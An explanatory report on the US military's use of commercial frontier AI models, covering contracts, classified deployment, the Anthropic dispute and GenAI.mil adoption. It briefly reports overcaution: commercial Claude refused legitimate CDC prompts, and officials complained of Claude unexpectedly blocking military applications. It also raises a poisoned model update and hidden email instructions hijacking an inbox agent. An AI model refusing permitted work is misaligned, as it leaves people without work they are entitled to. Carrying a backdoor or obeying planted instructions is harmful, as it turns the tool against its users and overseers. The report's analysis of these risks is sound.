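# Frontier AI in the US Military and Government Access to Commercial Models

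## What does it mean for a military to use a commercial AI model?

The US Department of Defense runs general-purpose AI models that private companies build and also sell to the public. Its staff use them for office work on unclassified networks and for intelligence and military operations on classified ones. OpenAI, Google and xAI are the main suppliers. The department's classified work depended on a model from a fourth company, Anthropic, until a dispute between the two in early 2026. Under an executive order, the department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and many of the court papers and official releases use that name.

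### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The ones the Pentagon buys are mostly large language models, which take in text, and often images and computer code, and produce text in reply. The developer starts with a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and usually most expensive stage of training, the network receives passages from an enormous collection of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. A training program compares each prediction with what came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and programming skill, although nobody wrote it in by hand or can simply read it off the numbers. The developer then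 trains the network further on examples of good answers, ratings, and problems with checkable solutions. This later training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough of the right chips can run the model, and running it does not change the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Some other developers publish their weights, and their models are called open-weight or, more loosely, open source.

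A chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, while an agent is a model with tools that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. If a supply officer asks how many spare engines a squadron has, a chatbot can work only from what the officer pastes in. An agent with access to the maintenance database can look up the figure, notice that it is out of date, check a second record, draft an order and, if its permissions allow, send it. Language models can give answers that depart from their developers' aims or repeat skewed judgments from their training data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that this danger grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. The order, issued in Anthropic's suit against the department, is among the fullest public accounts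 of how the military came to use a commercial model.

People inside the department use the word "agent" loosely. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 1, 2026) reports that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial models for unclassified work. But in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), an unnamed official said of the same portal, "I can't build agents." The word may well have meant different things in the two cases, since it can refer to a saved set of instructions for a chatbot or to a program that can act inside an inbox.

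Government customers often receive a variant of the commercial product, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil or xAI's Grok for Government. One reason is that the commercial version can refuse legitimate government requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who have good reason to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no evidence in the record that the agency was unhappy with the result.

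### The people, offices and companies

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sets the department's AI policy and signed the order that excluded Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is the department's chief technology officer and negotiated with Anthropic. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys AI tools and promotes their use across the department. The department formed it in 2022 from several older bodies, which DefenseScoop reported included the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The National Security Agency (NSA), also part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department.

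Anthropic makes Claude, which US defense and intelligence agencies began using in 2024, according to both courts that have heard the company's case. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced the appeals court's order in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, so recent Pentagon lists name SpaceX instead. Palantir sells the Maven Smart System, software that fuses intelligence and manages targets. Maven can use other companies' language models, and some classified users first got access to Claude through it.

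### Why the Pentagon buys

Training a frontier model takes vast numbers of specialized chips running for months, data centers to house them, and researchers whom a few companies have hired at salaries that no government pay scale can match. Those companies spread the cost over millions of customers. A defense department that trained its own model would bear the whole cost itself and would probably still fall behind, because the leading developers replace their best models every few months. When the CDAO (2025) announced its first large awards to these companies, it called its policy "commercial-first" and said the awards brought in the best American talent in the field. The four awards had a combined ceiling of $800 million, a small fraction of what Google alone spends on data centers in a year.

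A military that buys a commercial model depends on its supplier. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and that this was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals and leave troops with second-best tools. He had given a blunter reason in May, when he said that the department's one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted," as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

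His remedy was a set of agreements, announced on May 1, 2026, to put the technology of eight companies on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements did not provide eight interchangeable models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Reflection is a young company that makes open-weight models. Some of the eight were still settling terms on the day of the announcement, which gave neither prices nor dates for when the models would be available. In her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had released "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics."

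### Networks and Impact Levels

The US government sorts classified information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The military uses separate computer networks for different levels of classification. Unclassified work goes over NIPRNet, which connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. Secret material goes over SIPRNet, and top-secret material goes over the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. Someone at a SIPRNet terminal cannot open a public website, including a chatbot's, so a supplier has to make the model available from inside the classified environment.

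Commercial clouds complicate the arrangement because a company may own the machines and keep them in its own buildings. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network infrastructure, therefore publishes security rules for cloud services. Its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sets an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data are and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed them, altered them or cut off access to them.

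| Impact Level | Data it may hold | How users connect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Over the internet, to a cloud that may also serve the general public |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy protects, including some data that directly support military operations | Mainly through NIPRNet for military users |
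| 5 | Controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | Mainly through NIPRNet for military users |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Through SIPRNet or another approved circuit, to equipment separate from that of the provider's other customers |

The numbering has gaps because the department merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement mentions "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. DISA's own scale stops at 6, and the intelligence agencies offer their own clouds for data classified above secret. The rules are stricter at higher levels. For level 6, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) requires a contract that lets the department try to break into the service at any time and by any method.

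An Impact Level is a grade for data protection. Claude was authorized for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, so staff could put sensitive unclassified material into it. The authorization did not establish that Claude's answers were reliable enough for a given military task, since a service can meet every level 6 requirement and still run a model that misreads a satellite photograph.

The split between networks also explains why the Pentagon can seem to adopt the same product twice. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. It already offered Gemini when it added Grok and ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. By then the department had agreed to put all three companies' technology on classified networks, which have different security requirements and deployment methods.

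### The July 2025 awards

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the department may pay under each agreement, not the amount it has spent. OpenAI's award had come first, in a separate notice. According to DefenseScoop, that notice described the work as prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains." The CDAO wanted the four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which agents carry out some of the steps, but it did not name the missions. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) cites intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection as areas where the department had said it wanted AI. The article also notes that Grok had recently drawn criticism for repeated racist and antisemitic output after an update.

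A year later, The Intercept reported much more in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that it obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The papers describe a closer relationship than a software sale. The Pentagon could give the companies test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and join it in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through simulated crises. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

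One provision has the companies forecast the dangers of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the developers know best what is coming and can help the department "to avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this creates a conflict of interest. In her view, the forecasts so far have rested on thin evidence and favored risks that flatter the companies, such as an arms race, and independent assessment would serve the public better. Both points have merit, since the developer sees a new model first but also has a product to sell. The contracts show what the companies promised, but not how candid the forecasts have been or whether anyone at the Pentagon checked them against other evidence.

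### Timeline

- **2024:** US defense and intelligence agencies begin using Claude.
- **July 14, 2025:** The CDAO announces the four awards.
- **December 2025:** The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil.
- **January 9, 2026:** Hegseth issues an AI strategy memo that requires an "any lawful use" term in the department's AI contracts.
- **February 27, 2026:** Anthropic having refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier.
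- **May 1, 2026:** The Pentagon announces the agreements for classified networks.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to top models.
- **August 27, 2026:** A federal court in California rules the measures against Anthropic unlawful.
- **September 25, 2026:** A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a separate statute, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sought a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as open in November.

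### Control and early access

A contractor builds a missile to the military's specification, whereas a frontier model comes with behavior that its developer trained into it, often for a general market. It usually also comes with a usage policy, the contract terms that set out what customers may not do with it. The military and the developer can therefore disagree about who controls the model once the military has it. Hegseth maintains that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the department, but it would not license two uses that it thought its model could not perform safely. Control also depends partly on engineering, since a contract term means little if the supplier cannot see or change anything on a classified network.

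The other question is what the government may demand to see before anyone else has a model, and what it may do if it dislikes what it finds. As a customer, tester and regulator, the government has several reasons to want an early look. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps the NSA, but it also helps the NSA's opponents as soon as they can get it. Anthropic briefed senior officials on such a model, Mythos, before offering it to anyone outside the company in April 2026.

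## How does a model get onto a military network, and who can change it afterwards?

A commercial model reaches a military network as a copy of its weights, which a cloud company or a defense contractor then runs. Claude's route is unusually well documented because both sides had to explain it in Anthropic's lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its August 27 order. For technical points, it relied mainly on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government did not rebut his account of who can reach a deployed model, and its own lawyers relied on his description of the department's testing. Defense News reported that an appeals court has since sided with the Pentagon under another statute.

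### What the developer builds in

The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The commercial Claude has three kinds of protection against misuse and error. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which shapes its weights. Anthropic also runs separate software that looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy.

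Of Anthropic's safeguards, only the model's training keeps its full effect on a military network, because that effect is built into the weights. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The customer still promises to follow the usage policy, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the department does with the model.

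The developer's influence is therefore greatest before delivery, when it holds the only copy of the weights and can still decline to hand one over, but what it trains into the model lasts after delivery. If Claude has learned to refuse a certain request, it will refuse even on a network that no Anthropic employee can reach. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reports that a senior administration official complained in February 2026 that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to have Claude unexpectedly block some applications. If that happened during an operation, Anthropic would not have made the decision that day and could not reverse it remotely. The users would have to rephrase the request, turn to another model or wait for a new version.

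### Who runs the deployed copy

A company hosts a model by keeping the weights on servers with suitable chips and running software that sends prompts to the model and returns its answers. Claude Gov's host is either a cloud provider or a prime contractor, a company that holds the main contract with the department and hires subcontractors. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it provides the model. According to the evidence before the district court, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the deployed copy after that, or read the department's prompts.

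The deployed copy is also static, meaning its weights stay the same until someone installs a different model. It does not learn from its users or from Anthropic, so it cannot "drift" in the way Emil Michael described in a March 2 memo, which warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But it can go out of date. A model that finished training in January has no information about a missile battery's move in June unless someone adds it to the prompt.

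The department and its host can stop the model at any time by closing user accounts, disconnecting the application that calls the model or turning off the servers. A host could also do some of these things by mistake or during a dispute with the department, as could the operator of any other outsourced computer system. The court's findings on access concern Anthropic and do not show that hosts lack this power.

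A service in the developer's own cloud works differently. When someone types a question into Claude's website, the prompt goes to systems that Anthropic controls. The company can suspend the account, change the standing instructions that the model receives with every prompt, or switch the website to a new model overnight. Customers usually benefit because they get fixes and improvements without doing anything. A military commander might not want a tool that can change between planning an operation and carrying it out.

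| | Commercial model in the developer's own cloud | Claude Gov on a defense system |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the working copy of the weights | The developer | A cloud provider or prime contractor |
| Who can see prompts | The customer and, subject to its privacy terms, the developer | The department and possibly its host, but not the developer |
| What automatic monitoring can do | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that the developer cannot see |
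| How the model changes | The developer replaces it when it chooses | The department tests and approves a replacement |
| Who can switch it off | The developer or the customer | The department or its host |

A technical barrier separates Anthropic from its deployed model, but people can still pass on information. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the department's software vendors, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He did not identify any action Anthropic had taken to stop that use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department before the February rupture that the company did not object to it.

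### Clearance and authorization

The government approves the company and the cloud service separately. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month process. A facility clearance allows a company to support classified projects. The vetting covers matters such as foreign ownership and the trustworthiness of senior managers, not how well a model performs.

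The cloud service goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies share one security assessment of a service instead of each doing its own. In June 2025, Claude received authorization for Impact Levels 4 and 5, along with FedRAMP High, the program's top level, from the Defense Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The Defense Department has its own approvals for classified systems.

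By then, Claude Gov had been in use on the platforms of Anthropic's partners for about three months. A developer can evidently reach military users through a product that another company has already got approved. This saves much time and paperwork, but it puts the partner between the developer and the customer, and the department may have to consult two suppliers when something goes wrong.

Even models for unclassified work can take a long time to arrive. When GenAI.mil opened with only Gemini, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out, and ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to arrive. Vincent reported that both had authorization for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). After such a long wait, the military version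 may already be behind the commercial product when it arrives.

### Testing before use

Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the department and the cloud providers test its security and evaluate its behavior. The evaluators give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with baseline results from models and with human responses. Anthropic does not conduct or supervise the evaluation, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

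Suppose the task is to summarize intercepted messages. Evaluators could take 300 messages that analysts have already summarized, run them through the new model, and count the facts it leaves out or invents. They could also run the messages through the current model to see whether the new one is better. But the new model might do well on all 300 and still fail on a dialect missing from the sample, or respond strangely to a phrase nobody tried. The district court's account of the department's tests includes no scores or pass marks, so it shows that independent testing took place but not how demanding it was.

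The quality of these tests became important in the lawsuit because the government changed its account of the danger. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that live access was not the department's "true concern", and that Anthropic might instead supply a poisoned new version.

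The court took the shift as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. It also noted that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own tests would miss such tampering. But the later argument is better than the earlier one on engineering grounds. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than by patching it as a software company patches an operating system. Each replacement therefore lets the developer change what the military runs. Testing reduces that risk but can't eliminate it, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

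Every supplier of a frontier model poses the same risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no more dangerous in this respect than any other "black box" model. The department can also refuse a new version and keep using the one it has tested, whose faults it knows, but its adversaries may be moving to better models in the meantime.

### How users reach the model

Most staff who use a commercial model for unclassified work do so through GenAI.mil, where they type to it much as they would to a public chatbot. ChatGPT Mil started there with chat, files, projects and customized chatbots, and the department said more features would follow. One official told Vincent in September that the portal had no API access. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Without it, staff cannot build the model into their own software.

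In a product such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, users reach the model through software from a vendor other than the model's developer. An officer might click a button marked "summarize", and the software then gathers the relevant reports, adds instructions, sends everything to a language model and displays the reply. The vendor therefore controls much of the model's input. If the summary is wrong, the fault may lie in the model, the instructions or the selection of reports, and testing the model alone would catch only some of these errors.

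### OpenAI, Google and xAI

The court's findings about Anthropic do not automatically apply to the other suppliers. Different companies developed and hosted Claude, which separated the people who trained the model from military prompts. Google both trains Gemini and supplies it to GenAI.mil through its own cloud business, so that separation depends on encryption, staff access rules and contract terms.

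OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" as part of their deal. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo on February 27, as OpenAI was announcing the deal, and the government submitted a press account of the memo to the district court. His description is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to, because he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the customer. A safety layer usually means software around a model that screens prompts or answers. Whoever operates it can block a request without touching the weights, and can change the rules in minutes. OpenAI would therefore have more live control than Anthropic had if its own staff ran such a layer on a military network, and perhaps no more if the Pentagon ran it.

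Vincent lists Starshield AI as the supplier of Grok on GenAI.mil. Starshield is SpaceX's name for its government business. To compare the three companies' May 2026 agreements for classified networks with Claude's arrangements, an outsider would need to know who runs the servers, who keeps the prompts, who approves a new version and whether any filter can block a request. Senator Warren's complaint that the department had released almost no contractual details applies to all of these points.

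### What it takes to replace a model

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly after President Trump's order of February 27. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI service, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. These agencies mainly had to remove a tool, and they could look for a substitute later.

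The Pentagon could not do the same in the middle of a war with Iran. Claude was the first model on its classified networks, as an Anthropic spokesperson noted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), and contractors had built it into their own products. Even the official who was threatening to cut the company off told Axios there would have to be "an orderly replacement". Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months for the replacement. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and extended the ban to defense companies' contracts.

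The hosts had static copies of the weights, so Claude could keep working through those six months without daily action by Anthropic. Amodei had offered several times to help with a handover. The arrangement gave the department time, but someone still had to get other models to do the same jobs.

Replacing one language model with another can cause problems, even though nearly all of them accept and return text, because people build software and habits around a particular model. For example, a program might ask a model to list the vehicles in a report with their coordinates, then plot them on a map. Its programmers may have spent weeks adjusting the instructions until the model returned a clean list every time. Given the same instructions, a new model might add a polite opening sentence that crashes the program. That error is easy to find. But if the new model puts longitude before latitude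 in one list out of fifty, the map may show a truck in the wrong place for some time before anyone notices.

When a model is replaced, engineers have to rewrite instructions, reconnect databases and retest each application with the new model. Users also have to adjust. An analyst who has worked with one model for a year has learned how it signals uncertainty, what it tends to miss and which requests it refuses. A new model may be better on average but still mislead her, because it makes mistakes where she no longer checks for them.

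Defense contractors also moved to replace Claude. Within days, ten start-ups in the portfolio of J2 Ventures, a defense investor, had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC interview with the firm's managing partner. For some products, it is unclear what removing Claude would mean. The district court noted that contractors used Anthropic's technology to varying degrees to create the goods and services they supply to the government. Code that Claude helped write stays in a product after the company cancels its subscription, until someone rewrites it.

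### Did the department finish removing Claude?

In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems as replacements. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved, including the Maven and other Palantir work "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

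If these accounts are all correct, Maven changed models between late April and the middle of the summer. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Both models may therefore have entered the military's targeting software on classified networks before ordinary staff could use them on GenAI.mil for tasks such as travel forms. Maven and GenAI.mil have different hosts and approval processes, and replacing Claude in wartime was more urgent than adding a second chatbot. Still, this order makes it important to know how thoroughly the department tested the replacements in Maven.

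Michael's public evidence on that point was his report that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either. The comparison may have been unfair to Claude, since the department had little reason to install new versions of a model it was removing. It also gives outsiders no information about error rates, which matter more than speed when the output may influence a decision to strike.

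The 90% figure is vague. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) applies it to the classified AI workload. On August 26, the Russian business outlet BFM.ru had already reported the same number in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, but as the share of Anthropic's products that the department had removed. Either the work made little progress in the two weeks between the reports, or officials were repeating a round number. A percentage of workload can also understate the work that remains, because one heavily used application may count for more than dozens of small ones that are each hard to convert.

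The deadline is also unclear. The 180 days, counted from the March 5 memo, ended on September 1, and Michael later estimated that about a tenth of the work remained at that point. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by September 1, but TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes that date as earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline. The department may have since set a later deadline, or a separate one for contractors.

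Michael's promise to finish by the end of September was a forecast, not evidence that the department met the deadline. Other evidence suggests that the break was never as complete as the March memo required. The district court cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. If those reports are accurate, one part of the department was installing an Anthropic model while the others were under orders to remove theirs. Michael's 90% figure may not account for that use.

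### Depending on one supplier

Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum at a meeting on February 24, where he said that the department had many other vendors to choose from. It did, but three weeks later Stanley was still saying that a move to any of them was more than a month away, and other vendors are of little immediate use to a command whose software works only with one company's model.

Michael called the reliance on one model a mistake. He must have meant on the classified side, because GenAI.mil already had Gemini. The department has since signed up several suppliers, and an official told Vincent that the department was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense.

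Signing more suppliers is easier than being able to switch between them at short notice. To do that, the department would have to keep a second model authorized on the same network, connected to the same applications and tested on the same tasks, and repeat the testing whenever either supplier released a new version. This is expensive, and a program manager with a tight budget will be tempted to skip it. Even with several models inside Maven, the department would still depend on Palantir, because users would reach all of them through its software.

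Michael said that ChatGPT and Grok have different strengths depending on the mission. If commands use Grok for speed and ChatGPT for careful analysis, each command will build its software and habits around the model it favors, and losing either supplier could require another migration like the one from Claude.

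## What do military staff use these models for, and does it help?

Most military staff who use a commercial model use it for office work on GenAI.mil. When the Pentagon opened the portal with Google's Gemini in December 2025, Hegseth told staff by email to log in immediately and that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day," according to Lopez's Pentagon news article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

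### What GenAI.mil offers

Staff can chat with a model, ask it questions about documents they upload, search the web, and have it compile longer research reports. They got Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, eight weeks after Google's commercial customers, as Nextgov reported in *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026), but it did not become available on GenAI.mil until August 31, the same day as Grok.

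A Google tool called Agent Designer lets staff build AI assistants, or agents, by describing them in ordinary language. By late April they had built more than 100,000. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the portal in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* and found that the tool mainly produced customized chatbots. He built one that wrote a brief on personnel recovery news every morning, but it could not email the brief to him or his team. Staff had held about 870,000 sessions with agents by late May, according to CDO Magazine (2026). That averages fewer than nine sessions per agent, so people probably tried many of them once or twice and then stopped using them.

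Training is free. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up and that others were on a waiting list. He put the number of users at 1.5 million at the time. The department has also formed a task force, led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, that places technical experts in operational units to build AI into the units' routines. The 82nd Airborne Division was among the first units to receive them, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*.

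### What the user counts measure

Officials mostly cite the number of users as evidence of success, but their numbers conflict. Kelley reported that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users in early July (*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). On September 22, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, still said that 1.7 million people "have used" the portal (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). Within two days, Graham reported a senior official's figure of more than 2 million users in one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The total number of users can't be lower than the number in a single week, so at least one figure was wrong or out of date. It was probably Mazol's, which had hardly changed in almost three months.

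Michael made a stronger claim in June, telling an audience that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day," according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The department's other figures make this hard to believe. CDO Magazine cites a department post that reported 57 million prompts and 1.3 million users by late May, which is about 350,000 prompts a day since the launch, or roughly two a week per user. Usage would have had to more than quadruple within weeks for 1.5 million people to send even one prompt a day. Mazol's September estimate was much lower, at about half a million people using generative AI almost daily, though that is still a lot for a service less than a year old.

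The growth rate is also doubtful. Michael compared his 1.5 million with 80,000 AI users in December 2025, an increase of 1,775%. But staff already had NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for unclassified work that about 700,000 people used, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. SOAA is an advocacy group for special operations forces, so its figure is not official. If it is roughly right, many of the portal's "new" users had moved over from NIPRGPT.

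A user count shows that people opened the tool, but not whether they used the answer, whether it was right or whether they would have finished sooner without it. People may also log in because their superiors expect it. Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, told Nextgov that growth had been "organic" and that the department did not prescribe how staff used the tools. Yet Hegseth had told everyone to use them, and one official told Vincent in September that he would not accept any product his team had not run through AI at least once. He wanted to force them to learn a new skill, a reasonable aim, but his team would count as users even if AI made every product worse.

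### What staff do with the models

Much of the work is drafting. In Michael's favorite example, a staff member loads the relevant papers for an annual report that Congress requires on some program, and the model drafts in five hours what would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Kliger's team told Nextgov about a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency who cut the time to draft statements of work, the documents that define a contractor's work, "from weeks to hours." The faster drafting helped the lab secure $1 million in last-minute funding.

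Staff also write software with the models, often without training as programmers. Shaele Baker, a resource specialist at a Navy weapons range, used AI to rebuild the approval process for government purchase cards, and said her small team could now do the work of a team 30% larger. Lieutenant Jonathan Shepherd led the development of a tool that ranks a ship's outstanding maintenance jobs by urgency. Development took under six weeks and used free software available to government staff. SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy* describes both projects. At Navy Recruiting Command, a user built a personnel database in three months and estimated that it would otherwise have taken several years.

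Some of these tools handle more serious tasks than paperwork. Submarine Force Atlantic (2026) gave awards to five sailors in an AI competition. One had built a workflow that checks a reactor plant's maintenance schedule against the plant's current condition to prevent conflicts. Another sailor's tool forecasts underwater noise from naval weather messages. The people who build such tools know the job well, which is a great advantage over a distant software contractor. But a sailor may transfer within a few years, leaving someone else to maintain a tool that only its author understands. A mistake in a reactor's maintenance schedule can also do more harm than a mistake in routine paperwork.

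A talk hosted by IT Revolution describes a Navy trial of an assistant for radar maintenance, which runs on local computers because ships at sea cannot rely on a cloud portal. The assistant finds relevant passages in stored documents and gives them to the model along with the technician's question. The Navy has to fit such systems into ships it designed decades ago, which have little bandwidth and networks cut off from the outside.

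Officials have published much less about intelligence and planning, because most of that work happens on classified networks. Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread across the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which restrict information even among people with clearances. Michael also expects the models to help with weapons design. He said they could, for instance, speed up the creation of "digital twins," computer models on which engineers test a weapon before they build it, but he gave no example of a weapon that AI had improved.

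Even less is publicly known about cyber work. The National Security Agency has reportedly deployed Mythos, which it could use to find and fix holes in its own systems or to break into an opponent's. The time savings that the Pentagon advertises come from office work, so outsiders can't use them to judge how well a model does either of these tasks.

### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

Another official told Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey." This official pays for Claude at home and said it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the lack of an API, a way to build agents and access to GenAI.mil from inside an email inbox, not on the quality of the approved models.

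Suppose an officer has forty emails from different units about how many spare generators they have. A commercial agent with access to the inbox could read the emails, fill in a spreadsheet and send it to the officer's commander. When Schaeffer reviewed GenAI.mil, its agents could use only public sources and uploaded files, not email or SharePoint, where many offices keep their documents. The portal also could not produce a spreadsheet file. The officer would have to save the emails, upload them, ask for a table, paste the text into a spreadsheet and send it by hand. The model could not refer to earlier conversations, so the officer could not pick up the work in a new chat the next day without providing the information again.

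Schaeffer's review also seems to conflict with the official's list, because it describes an agent builder and a recently released API. Some users had trouble connecting to the API, though. Perhaps the official lacked access to these features, or meant agents that can do more than chat. The new models may have narrowed the gap, since the department promised "projects" in ChatGPT and "persistent projects" in Grok, but both models had arrived before Vincent spoke to the official.

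The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and the official presumably does different work at home, without sensitive data. But the explanation is plausible, because a faster model saves little time if people still have to move its output from one program to another.

Some of the missing connections protect the department, because an agent that can read an inbox also reads whatever strangers send there, and a hidden instruction in an email could make it act against its user's interests. Computing power is another constraint, because an agent that takes fifty steps calls the model at least fifty times. Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wants staff to use models no larger than a task needs. The Pentagon has asked Congress for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers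 and related infrastructure.

### Letting AI manage secrets

On October 5, 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a trial of AI for deciding what information is secret. His memo calls for an "initial small-scale deployment" within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The department will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The Air Force's top civilian official will run the trial.

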